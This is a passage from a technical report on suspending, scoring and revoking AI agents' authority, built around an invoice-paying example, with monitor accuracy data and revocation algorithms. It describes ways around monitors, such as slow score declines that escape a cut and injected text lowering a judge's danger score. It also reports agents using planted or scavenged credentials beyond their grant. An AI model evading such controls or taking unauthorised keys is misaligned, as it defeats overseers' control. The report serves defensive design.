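| M | Any agent's work under M's grant | M's grant and every link below it | To any agent or employee M may appoint | Yes, within M's own authority |
| M's deputy, while M is unavailable | Same as M | Same as M | To agents and employees M has approved | Yes, but never beyond M's original limits |
| L | V's work for L | L's link to V | V's work for L | V's work for L |
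| P | R and Q | Its links to R and Q | To agents M has approved | Only after a suspension P imposed |
| Q | V's supplier checks | Its link to V | No | Only after a suspension Q imposed |
| Operator | Any agent | Leaked or stolen tokens | No | After a technical fault, with M's consent |
| Bank | Payments through its service | No | No | Only after a block the bank imposed |
| Clerk | Any agent's work on the invoices | No | To the clerk, within the clerk's own payment limit | After checking the facts behind an alarm |
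| Automated monitor | Any agent's work on the invoices | No | No | No |
| V | W's help to V | Its link to W | No | Only after a suspension V imposed |

Q's row needs an extra safeguard. Q gave V the task of checking suppliers, so under the usual rule Q may take it away, and a misled Q could dismiss V to avoid the check. The payment gateway should therefore require V's confirmation for every new supplier or account, so that those payments stop if Q dismisses V.

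The gateway should also record each suspension separately. The clerk's telephone call may settle the question about the bank details, but it does nothing about a stolen token. If the operator has suspended Q over the token, Q stays suspended until the operator has dealt with the theft. A single on-off setting would let the clerk lift both suspensions by accident.

### Easy to stop, hard to restart

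Almost every party in the table can stop some of the work, but after a fraud alarm only M, the deputy or the clerk can put Q back to work. The reason is the difference in cost. Suppose an hour's suspension costs the company $200, and a thief who controlled Q could take the remaining $32,000. If p is the probability that the alarm is genuine, suspension is worthwhile when

p × $32,000 > $200

or when p is above 0.625 per cent. The company should stop Q even if only one such alarm in 150 is genuine. Restoring Q by mistake exposes the same $32,000, while another hour's wait costs another $200, so whoever restores Q needs much stronger evidence than whoever stops it.

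Spreading the power to suspend also makes it less likely that everyone misses a fraud. If seven parties each notice half of all frauds, independently of one another, fewer than one fraud in a hundred escapes all seven. But wrongful suspensions also become more frequent. If each party wrongly suspends Q on 2 per cent of days, again independently, Q loses time on about 13 per cent of days. In practice the seven are not independent, and a party that relies on the same invoices as Q adds less protection than these figures suggest.

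US agencies also recommend making it easier to stop an agent than to restart it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to organisations that deploy them. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, organisations should be able to block or end an agent's activity quickly, but should start or resume work only when their leadership is satisfied with the risk. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists what they should test before a restart, including the monitors, the logs, the limits on network access and the shutdown mechanism. A monitor outage is also a reason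 for shutdown.

The three agencies wrote these practices for agents that depart from their instructions on their own. Their definition of a control incident excludes actions directed by an adversary, so it would not cover a malicious invoice that misled Q. M's company can use the procedure, but it also has to plan for an adversary who knows it.

Such an opponent could trigger suspensions deliberately. The calculation above treats alarms as accidents, but a competitor could keep Q idle all week by emailing three forged change-of-bank notices every morning. Staff who saw a false alarm every day might start lifting suspensions without making a telephone call first, which would help a thief. Requiring several parties to agree before anyone could suspend Q would stop the competitor, but it would also give a real thief more time.

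A narrower response makes the false alarm less valuable. The monitor could hold only the payments to the three suppliers whose details changed and let Q pay everyone else. Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, a case study in IMDA's framework, works on this principle. A developer can permanently approve a type of command, but the software can ask for approval again if a later command of that type looks suspicious.

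Time limits on suspensions are only a partial solution. If Q regained its full permissions after fifteen minutes without a review, a thief could wait. But if the suspension lasted until someone lifted it, a false alarm on a Friday night could stop payments until Monday. The company could instead alert a second person after fifteen minutes and, if nobody answered, let Q make small payments to suppliers whose details hadn't changed.

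Stopping can also do more harm than continuing. If a factory will lose $40,000 without a part that Q is about to pay for, suspending Q costs more than the whole sum at risk. Bucci and colleagues would normally have the system refuse an action when it cannot confirm the authority for it. They accept exceptions for emergency access, safety-critical systems and other cases where refusal would do more harm, if the designers explicitly justify each one. At nine o'clock, M could list the critical suppliers and say who may release a payment to them during a suspension.

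Some suspensions don't need a person to lift them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* gives the example of a trading agent whose tests assumed a calm market. When the market is disrupted, the system reduces the agent's authority even though the agent hasn't changed. In tests with a simulated broker, the system reduced and restored authority as the evidence changed. Automatic recovery makes sense where the cause is measurable and outside the agent's influence, such as an outage at the bank. It doesn't suit suspected fraud, because a thief could fake the evidence needed to restore authority.

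### Legal duties and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to intervene in systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them, override their output and bring them to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer with reason to believe that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

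Neither article says how to divide these powers along a delegation chain or who may restart a system. A stop button on P would not necessarily stop Q, which holds its own token and may run on another company's machines.

The two duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, reports, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the human oversight duties along with other high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

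| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems used in the fields listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
| AI embedded in products that EU safety law regulates | 2 August 2028 |

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Both articles are in those sections. Enforcement also depends on national authorities, which several member states have yet to appoint, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. These duties probably would not apply to M's agents, because Annex III does not list paying suppliers' invoices, but they probably would apply to an agent that screened job applicants.

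In the United States, NIST is still developing its guidance on agents' identity and authority, a project that began with a concept paper in February 2026. On 27 October, Booth and colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Under these principles, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and humans should become involved as the stakes rise. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, and a practice guide with worked examples is still to come. According to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*, NIST has also warned against overusing human approvals, because constant requests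 tire the people who answer them.

Singapore's framework is more specific about interventions. The government launched it in January 2026. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. Under this guidance, organisations should match the intervention to the severity of the alert. They can leave a minor alert for a scheduled review, halt the agent after a serious one until a person has assessed it, and consider terminating the agent after a catastrophic failure.

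IMDA also recommends denying an action by default when the human supervisors are unreachable, whereas the Decentralized Identity Foundation's threat model lets agents continue under earlier instructions while a grantor is briefly away. A company can follow both by separating routine actions from those that need approval. While M is on a flight, Q can keep paying known suppliers at their usual accounts, but a payment to a changed account needs approval from the clerk or the deputy.

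## Turning risk signals into changes of authority

M's company has given an automated monitor the power to suspend any agent working on the invoices. The company still has to decide what the monitor should react to and how much authority an agent should lose each time. Q will get little done if the monitor reacts to every oddity, but by the time anyone is certain of a fraud, the money may be gone.

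### What the monitor can look for

Almost every risk signal has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one:

| Signal | In the invoice run | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy violation | Q asks to pay $60,000 and the gateway refuses | Q misread a decimal point |
| Unusual behaviour | Q makes forty payments in a minute | It is the last working day of the month |
| Use of a planted credential | Q signs in with a key that the operator left in a folder as bait | Q's own key failed, and it tried the one it found |
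| Failed integrity check | Q's model no longer matches the one M approved | The provider installed a routine update |
| High stakes | Q is about to send $30,000 to a new account | The company has bought a machine from a new supplier |

A refused request does no damage, but it can still indicate risk. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gateway that lowers an agent's trust score after every refusal, because an agent searching for a gap in the policy accumulates refusals. The Internet-Draft *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) uses simple counts to detect unusual behaviour. It adds risk points to an action if the agent has repeated the same type of action more than ten times in a minute, or if it is contacting an internet domain for the first time.

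Nelson's draft also covers integrity checks. When M delegates the work, M signs a record that can include a hash of the model's identity, version, instructions and settings. If somebody later swaps the model, the hash no longer matches. The draft calls for blocking a malicious substitution, but for asking the user to authorise the agent again after a provider's update.

The stakes of the next action are a different kind of signal, since they reveal nothing about whether the agent has gone wrong. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agents' permissions, combine them with trust in a ratio:

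safety margin = (trust in the agent's information × trust in its intention) ÷ risk of the action

If the margin is above an upper threshold, the agent acts alone. Between the two thresholds, the system asks a human, and below the lower one, it refuses. Suppose the two trust values for Q are 0.9 and 0.8, and the company sets its thresholds at 1 and 2. A $300 payment to a known supplier, with a risk of 0.2, has a margin of 3.6, so Q makes it. A $30,000 payment to a new account, with a risk of 0.9, has a margin of 0.8, so the system refuses it even though nothing about Q has changed.

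A signal can also show that earlier evidence no longer applies. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* distinguishes whether evidence is still valid from whether it still fits the current situation. In its trading example, tests from a calm market remain valid after a disruption but no longer fit the conditions. The paper also treats a monitor's output as evidence for a policy to interpret rather than as a decision, which is sensible because monitors make errors.

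### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that the company's agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. On average, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109.4 | 9,890.6 | 10,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 109.4 alarms are right, or about 9 per cent. In general, if π is the share of actions that are harmful, r the share of harmful actions that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless actions that it flags, then

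share of alarms that are right = πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f)

When harm is this rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, f. Even a detector that caught every harmful action would be right in only 9.1 per cent of its alarms. Reducing f from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to 49 per cent.

Published tests tend to understate this problem because they contain a far higher share of attacks than ordinary work does. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test samples. They then estimated how detectors would perform if only 2 per cent of sessions were hijacked. One of their detectors scored a randomly chosen hijacked session above a randomly chosen sound one 88 per cent of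 the time. At its working threshold, however, only 7.6 per cent of its alarms would be correct, or about twelve false alarms for every true one. The share of correct alarms ranged from 3.9 to 11.7 per cent, depending on how many of the sound sessions resembled attacks.

A detector's error rates may not carry over to a new workplace either. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark, AgentDrift, and tested them on recorded sessions from another, AgentDojo, where none did better than chance. AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, was much better at distinguishing attacked sessions from normal ones. But when it ran on an openly available model, about 90 per cent of the alarms from its standard decision rule would have been false at a 2 per cent attack rate. M's company therefore needs to measure any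 detector's false-alarm rate on its own invoices before letting that detector change an agent's authority.

Detectors differ greatly in accuracy. When 8.1 per cent of cases involved rogue behaviour, *StepShield* (2026) found that 60 per cent of a language-model judge's alarms were right, against 9 per cent for a fixed-pattern matcher. The judge wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of harmless cases and the pattern matcher 78 per cent. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends setting the threshold by the number of alarms that staff can handle. At ten minutes each, the 109 alarms at M's company would take a clerk about 18 hours.

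The best figures from real use come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews risky actions before they run. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. At those error rates, the 10,000 actions in the example would produce about 8 true alarms and 40 false ones, so about one in six alarms would be true.

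Handing every decision to a person isn't necessarily safer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a later test in which human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while the automatic mode blocked 937 (89 per cent). The testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after answering 50 or more prompts.

### Matching the response to the strength of the alarm

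An alarm that is right 9 per cent of the time is a good enough reason to hold a payment, because under the costs assumed for M's company, an hour's suspension was worthwhile if more than 0.625 per cent of alarms were genuine. But it is a poor reason to take an action the company can't undo. If every alarm led to revocation, the company would withdraw about a hundred sound grants to stop nine or ten harmful actions, and would then have to replace each of those grants and perhaps the agent too. Erasing Q's working memory would be worse, because the company may need it to find out which suppliers Q has paid.

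More evidence can justify a stronger response. Suppose a second detector has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first. About 9 of the 10 harmful actions and only 1 of the 9,990 harmless ones would trigger both detectors, so 90 per cent of the double alarms would be right. The company could hold a payment after one alarm and revoke Q's grant after two. But if two language models read the same invoice, their mistakes would not be independent, so the clerk's telephone call to the supplier would be better as the second piece of evidence.

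The response to a risk signal should also depend on whether the company can undo the agent's action. The gateway should hold a suspicious payment before it goes out, but R can keep reading invoices while the clerk looks into an alarm.

When the classifier in Claude Code flags an action, it blocks only that action and leaves the agent running. The agent receives the reason and may try a safer route, so it usually recovers from a false alarm with one retry. After three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session, the system stops the agent and hands the decision to the human. If no human is present, it ends the process.

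The limit of twenty refusals per session might not suit an agent that runs all day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, an honest agent would reach twenty refusals after about 5,000 tool calls, on average. M's company could instead count refusals per thousand actions. Three false refusals in a row would be extremely rare if the errors were independent, but an agent that keeps retrying a wrongly refused step could produce them quickly.

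### An alarm from a planted credential

Security teams plant fake keys and decoy servers that legitimate users have no reason to touch. Any contact with them is therefore a much stronger risk signal than an unusual pattern of payments. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested whether such contact could automatically cut off one client while others kept working.

The test ran on Google Cloud with a mock records service. Ghifiardi gave the attacking client a valid token, so only the alert could stop it. The client logged in to a decoy server, which raised an alert. A small program confirmed that the alert came from the real decoy, signed it and passed it to the gateway. The gateway blocked the client for 15 minutes and refused its next request for records within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login. A legitimate client completed all 100 requests after the block.

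The 303 milliseconds come from a single run, and an earlier version of the gateway took 266 milliseconds, also in one run. The 303 milliseconds also exclude the time before an attacker touches the bait. In a separate trial with several agents, three attacking agents used a planted key 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it and kept their access until then. A larger company would also have to deliver the decision to every gateway that accepts the client's token.

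The gateway rejected alerts that were forged, replayed, or more than 30 seconds old. Without these checks, anyone who could imitate the decoy could shut out any agent.

In another trial, the gateway revoked a legitimate agent by mistake. The agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it found a planted key at a debugging address and used that instead. A person with a working key would probably leave a stray one alone, but a language model may treat any key it finds as a way to complete the task. In a similar case from Anthropic's log of incidents, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys. An agent that uses a planted key has therefore done something it shouldn't, but an attacker may not control it. For this reason, Ghifiardi recommends narrow and reversible responses, such as the 15-minute block.

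Planting a fake key also doesn't replace fixing the leak. Ghifiardi ran 60 sessions in which a small language model tried to steal records through a leaked key. The model succeeded in all 20 sessions with the leak open and in none of the 20 with the leak closed. Replacing the leaked key with a fake one prevented no more thefts than closing the leak did, but it let the gateway identify and block the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. All these trials used small models and one mock service.

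### A score that sets the level of authority

A planted key gives a yes-or-no signal, but most signals are a matter of degree, so many designers combine them into a score. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, specify such a rule completely and measure how it behaves. Their Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy, or TRAP, takes three readings between 0 and 1 at regular intervals: trust in the agent, the stability of its operation, and the risk in its surroundings. It combines them as follows:

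score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

The score corresponds to one of six levels of authority. Shihab and colleagues leave the levels abstract, and the right-hand column here shows how M's company might apply them to Q:

| Level | Score | What Q might be allowed to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 0.20 | Nothing |
| 1 | 0.20 to 0.35 | Draft payments for a person to send |
| 2 | 0.35 to 0.50 | Pay known suppliers up to $1,000 |
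| 3 | 0.50 to 0.65 | Pay known suppliers up to $5,000 |
| 4 | 0.65 to 0.80 | Pay known suppliers any sum within M's limit |
| 5 | 0.80 or more | Also pay new suppliers that V has confirmed |

A score exactly on a boundary belongs to the higher level. The agent starts at the level that matches its first score. After that, the rule applies one of three steps to each new reading:

1. **Cut.** If the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last reading, the agent drops at once to the level that matches the new score.
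2. **Rise.** Otherwise, if the score is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current level, the reading qualifies for a rise. After three qualifying readings in a row, the agent moves up one level and the count starts again.
3. **Hold.** Otherwise, the agent keeps its level and the count returns to zero.

Suppose Q starts the morning with trust of 0.70, stability of 0.75 and risk of 0.20. Its score is 0.35 + 0.225 − 0.04 = 0.535, so it works at level 3. When three suppliers change their bank details, trust falls to 0.40, stability falls to 0.60 and risk rises to 0.70. The score becomes 0.20 + 0.18 − 0.14 = 0.24. Because the fall of 0.295 is above 0.10, Q drops straight to level 1 and can only draft payments.

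The clerk then telephones the suppliers and finds everything in order, and the readings return to their morning values. Three readings at Q's normal score of 0.535 lift it to level 2, which requires 0.40. Returning to level 3 requires three readings of at least 0.55, so Q stays at level 2 as long as its readings remain normal, even though it held level 3 under the same conditions in the morning. An agent that starts below the top level can never reach it, because the highest possible score is 0.80 and a rise from level 4 requires 0.85.

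Shihab and colleagues found the same dependence on history. Under one set of readings with a score of 0.536, an agent that arrived at level 0 and an agent that arrived at level 3 both stayed at those levels. An auditor therefore can't tell from an agent's level how it is behaving now. If M's company used this rule, the clerk would need the power to return Q to its earlier level after settling an alarm.

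### When the decline is slow

TRAP can lower an agent's level only after a sharp fall between two readings. If the same decline in Q's readings takes ten equal steps, the score drops by 0.0295 each time, and TRAP never lowers Q's level. The table compares TRAP with a symmetric rule that Shihab and colleagues used in their tests. That rule lowers an agent by one level after three consecutive readings more than 0.05 below the bottom of its current level.

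| Step | Score | Level that matches the score | Q's level under TRAP | Q's level under the symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.535 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.506 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.476 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.447 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.417 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.388 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.358 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.329 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.299 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.270 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.240 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

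At the end, Q can still pay known suppliers $5,000 at a time, although its score is high enough only for drafting. Even three equal steps would have avoided the cut, since each would lower the score by about 0.098. An attacker who knew the rule and could influence the readings could avoid the cut by making the score fall gradually.

Shihab and colleagues tested both rules on 100 simulated sequences of readings. Conditions worsened at interval 40 of each sequence and began to recover at interval 60. During those 20 bad intervals, they counted how often an agent's level was higher than the one that matched its score. These are the averages:

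| Rule | Sudden decline | Over 5 intervals | Over 10 intervals | Over 20 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 0.81 | 18.92 | 18.15 | 15.89 |
| Symmetric rule | 9.79 | 10.12 | 10.28 | 9.85 |
| Level never changes | 19.85 | 19.05 | 17.89 | 15.41 |

TRAP did very well after a sudden decline. It cut authority in the same interval, two intervals before the symmetric rule, and began to restore it after an average of 10.7 intervals of recovery, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule. When the decline was gradual, TRAP did no better than leaving the agent's authority unchanged. It reduced authority in only four of the 300 gradual sequences, and each of those four contained one fall of more than 0.10. The figure for the longest decline is lower because the score took longer to drop below the agent's level, not because the rule worked better.

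These tests used random numbers as readings and involved no agent. The measure of excess authority relies on the same score as the rule. The tests therefore show that TRAP can fail to follow its own score, but not whether that score reflects real danger.

### Adding a floor without constant switching

An obvious fix is to set a minimum score and have any agent that falls below it lose its current level, however slowly its score fell. Shihab and colleagues suggest combining the immediate cut with a fallback of this kind, but they haven't tested it.

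To handle Q's slow decline, the company could set each floor 0.05 below the bottom of the level and act on a single reading. Q would drop to level 2 at step 3, when its score falls below 0.45, and to level 1 at step 8, when it falls below 0.30. Q would have too much authority at two of the ten steps, compared with six under the symmetric rule and nine under TRAP. But one faulty reading could trigger a mistaken cut in Q's authority. Waiting for a second reading would prevent some of these mistakes but would leave Q with its old permissions for longer.

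Setting the floor below the boundary between two levels keeps small movements in the score from changing an agent's level. Suppose Q's score wavers between 0.49 and 0.51. If the company used 0.50 both to lower Q to level 2 and to raise it to level 3, Q would change level at every reading, and the gateway might accept a $3,000 payment and refuse the next one a minute later. If Q instead falls at 0.45 and rises at 0.55, its level stays the same. A thermostat works the same way when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) applies it to agents by allowing a decision to be reversed only if the reversal brings at least a minimum improvement.

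That paper also warns that a slow reaction can turn a correction into a sustained oscillation. This could happen to Q if the risk reading depends on how much money Q moves. Cutting Q's authority would reduce its payments, which would lower the risk reading and restore Q's authority. The reading would then rise again. A wider gap would slow this cycle without ending it. The company could avoid the cycle by basing the risk reading on things that Q's authority level doesn't affect, such as changes to suppliers' bank details.

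Gaps also can't make up for an erratic signal. In Shihab and colleagues' tests, one policy applied TRAP's rule to the risk reading alone, which the simulator generated anew at each interval. That policy changed the agent's level about six times per sequence, compared with about three for the combined score, and it granted 24 per cent of its increases while conditions were bad.

Some designs limit how far one event can change an agent's authority. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) scores agents' tools out of 100, with thresholds at 80, 70, 50 and 20. A single event can lower the score by up to 30 points. A tool that falls from 75 to 45 passes two thresholds, but the system moves it down by only one state. This prevents an overreaction to one bad reading, but it also gives a compromised tool more time to act. For a payment agent, TRAP's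 direct drop seems the better choice, as long as the clerk can reverse it quickly.

### Scores that count anomalies

Other designs lower an agent's score for each suspicious event and raise it for good behaviour. They compare the score with fixed thresholds, so a series of small problems can eventually reduce the agent's authority. In AgentCap, an agent starts with a trust score of 0.8. Each anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, taking it to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. After the second anomaly, the agent can no longer change anything. After the third, the system isolates it and revokes all its authority. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao varied the settings in 23 ways and found that isolation took between one and ten anomalies.

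Recovery is much slower. Each normal outcome closes 1 per cent of the gap between the score and 1, so after one anomaly the agent needs 79 normal outcomes to return to 0.8, the minimum score for sending money under the paper's sample banking policy. A single false alarm could therefore stop Q from paying anyone for most of the morning.

Retrying would lower Q's score further. The gateway would refuse the next payment because of the low score, and each refusal counts as another anomaly. After one false alarm and two retries, Q's score would be 0.27 and the system would isolate it. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of actions could cause this for an honest agent about once in every hundred actions. The company could prevent this by not counting refusals caused by the low score.

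Nelson's draft has a more forgiving score. An agent starts at 100, faces closer scrutiny below 30, and can do nothing below 10. By default, a detected prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material the agent reads, lowers the score by 0.8 points, and each clean action restores 0.01. Ignoring recovery, an agent would have to trigger 88 injection alarms to fall below 30 and 113 to fall below 10. Because the anomaly weights run from 0 to 1 while the score runs from 0 to 100, the score would hardly ever change how an agent is treated at a company that adopted the defaults. The company could fix this by raising the draft's adjustable decay rate. At a rate of 30, each injection alarm would subtract 24 points, and three would bring the score to 28.

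Most of the protection in the draft comes from a separate risk score for each action. By default, an action needs approval at 40 points and the system blocks it at 70. A pattern that looks like a prompt injection adds 40 points, so a single match requires approval. If the action also sends sensitive data to an outside address, it gets another 30 points, and the system blocks it at the total of 70. When an agent's trust score falls below 30, the system multiplies these points. At a trust score of 25 the multiplier is 1.75, so a rapid series of identical actions, normally worth 25 points, scores about 44 and needs approval.

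The draft also addresses an agent that builds up trust between attacks. Under the trust score alone, 80 clean actions offset one detected injection. Nelson therefore adds a second budget of 100 points that good behaviour never restores. Anomalies reduce it by the same weights, and it also loses 3.6 points an hour. When it reaches 10, the session ends. But a new grant comes with a full budget, so an agent that has used up its budget could start again. M's company could prevent this by keeping the total for M's original grant, as it would with the history of forbidden combinations. The draft is one person's proposal and expires on 15 December 2026 unless Nelson renews it.

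### Prohibitions that no score can override

In any weighted score, a good reading can make up for a bad one. In TRAP, risk can lower the score by at most 0.20. Even at maximum risk, an agent with perfect trust and stability would score 0.60 and could hold level 3. At that level, Q could pay suppliers $5,000 at a time.

In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) argues that some conditions must be gates that an action has to pass regardless of its other results. The action doesn't go ahead if it fails a gate or the system can't determine the result. *Right-to-Act* (2026) calls such a rule non-compensatory, because no number of satisfied conditions can make up for one that fails. One reason for this strictness, given in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, is that skill at a task is no evidence that an agent will resist a malicious instruction. Q's record of correct payments should therefore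 not count in favour of an unconfirmed bank account.

Zabolotnii gives an example from a software vendor's documentation, in which a rule adds three weighted probabilities and quarantines a message if the total reaches 0.6. A message that is 85 per cent likely to be a request for a password scores only 0.38 on that probability alone and gets through. In a test on constructed cases of a coding agent proposing changes to files, a rule with the same weights and threshold admitted 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked.

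But with other weights and a threshold of 0.05, the score made the same decision as the gates in every case. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no signals that can each occur alone, the two always agree if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any single warning is then enough to refuse the action, as it is with gates. A company that prefers a score can check its settings against this condition.

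Another weakness of scores from a language model is that the text the model reads can influence them. Zabolotnii cites a system that paused any action with a danger score of at least 3 out of 10. When testers inserted a fake user message, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and the score fell below the threshold in 12 of 30 runs. A gate that compares the account number with a trusted directory doesn't have this weakness, because persuasive text in an invoice doesn't affect the comparison.

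A company can still use a score alongside its gates. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proposes using risk estimates to choose which actions need review, but not to override a fixed rule. Nelson's draft likewise keeps the user's explicit prohibitions in force whatever the operator later tells the agent. For Q, the gates could require the payment to fit within M's remaining limit, Q's grant to be current, and V to have confirmed any new account. The company would then use Q's score to set how much Q may pay without asking the clerk.

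Neither approach helps against a problem that no detector looks for. Zabolotnii had another company's AI system, which had not seen the gates, write 124 new cases. The gates admitted 35 of the 79 harmful ones, and the tuned score admitted the same 35. Some of these were outside what the detectors were meant to catch, but after Zabolotnii excluded such cases, 16 of the remaining 62 still got through. If M's company has no check for a supplier who submits the same bill twice under different invoice numbers, Q will pay it twice with either approach.

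## Working out which agents lose authority, including in loops

Suppose the clerk calls the three suppliers and learns that one of them never changed its bank. P's link to Q must then be revoked, and the gateways need information on which agents have lost which permissions. Q is an easy case, but V is harder because it also works for the legal department, and W gets its authority from V.

### Comparing the graph before and after the cut

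Liu and colleagues find the affected agents by subtraction. Their method starts at the root principals, follows every valid delegation link and marks each agent it reaches. It then removes the link and repeats the search. The agents it marked the first time but not the second have lost their authority:

agents that lose authority = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

Here G is the delegation graph, e is the revoked link, and reach(G) is the set of agents connected to a root by a chain of valid links.

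The company has to run this calculation separately for each permission. When it cuts the link from P to Q, the results are:

| Permission | Agents that hold it before the cut | Agents that lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices | P, R | None |
| Paying invoices | P, Q | Q |
| Checking suppliers | P, Q, V | Q, V |
| Legal work | V, W | None |

V and W keep only what the legal department gave them. If the company ran the calculation once, on a graph that mixed all the permissions, V would stay on the list of authorised agents because L's chain still reaches it. A gateway that verified only that V was authorised would then let V keep checking M's suppliers.

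The search itself is fast. On generated graphs of 2,000 agents, it took a median of 2.15 milliseconds.

### Removing too many agents or too few

Many systems use simpler rules, which can take authority from agents that should have kept it (over-revocation) or leave it with agents that should have lost it (under-revocation).

A cascade removes the agent at the end of the link and everything below it, so it tends to revoke too much. Applied to Q, it would remove V and W completely and stop the legal department's work. If a cascade stays within one company's records, it tends to miss agents that should lose authority. For example, if V ran on an outside credit-checking firm's servers, M's company would remove Q but not V, which could keep using the company's supplier files.

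Liu and colleagues measured how often these rules fail on workflows built with LangGraph, a widely used framework for connecting agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had several grantors, and in 8 the sharing crossed organisations. They then withdrew one link at a time and compared the rules:

| Rule | Share of 1,960 withdrawals with the correct result | Shared agents preserved, out of 320 |
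|---|---|---|
| Compare the graph before and after | 100% | 320 |
| Cascade through everything below the link | 35.7% | 0 |
| Cascade within one organisation | 49.0% | Not reported |

The first row is correct by definition, since Liu and colleagues used that rule to decide what counted as correct, so only the other two rows are informative. The cascade within one organisation missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed a boundary. But the 20 runs of each combination had the same structure, so the 320 cases amount to about 16 different ones, and the researchers chose the workflows themselves.

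Liu and colleagues extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 LangGraph applications written by other people, and 31 of the graphs contained an agent that several others could call. They could replay revocations on only the 18 graphs without loops. In those 18, a cascade produced the wrong result for 54.9 per cent of links. The graphs show which agents can call which, and a call isn't always a grant of authority, so the figure is a rough guide to how often companies would meet the problem.

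The bank may want to check the result without seeing the company's whole delegation graph. Under VERA, the company sends the bank a signed bundle with a valid chain for each agent that keeps its authority and a full list of incoming grants for each agent that loses it. The organisation that runs each agent signs that agent's list, so M's company can't make V look unauthorised by leaving out L's grant. A separate signed roster ensures that every agent appears in one group or the other. The bundle was about two-thirds the size of the full record. The bundle proves the result only for the revocations the bank has received, and doesn't protect against an organisation that signs contradictory lists.

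### Revoking several links at once

Suppose Q and L have each given V access to the supplier files. Revoking either grant alone leaves V with access through the other. If the company revokes both at the same time, and two programs each calculate the effect of one revocation on the same copy of the graph, both will report that no agent loses access, and V will keep its access even though neither grant remains.

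The company has to remove both links and then run the search:

agents that lose authority = reach(G) − reach(G without all the revoked links)

Liu and colleagues tested the faulty method on random graphs with 80 agents, revoking two to four links into a shared agent each time. Adding up the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of 39,991 cases. In real systems, several links are likely to be revoked at once when a project ends or someone steals a grantor's key, which is also when an agent that wrongly keeps its authority does the most harm.

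Processing the revocations one after another also works if the program updates the graph after each one. In the example, the second calculation would start from a graph without Q's grant, so it would show that V had lost its last source of access.

### When one approval is not enough

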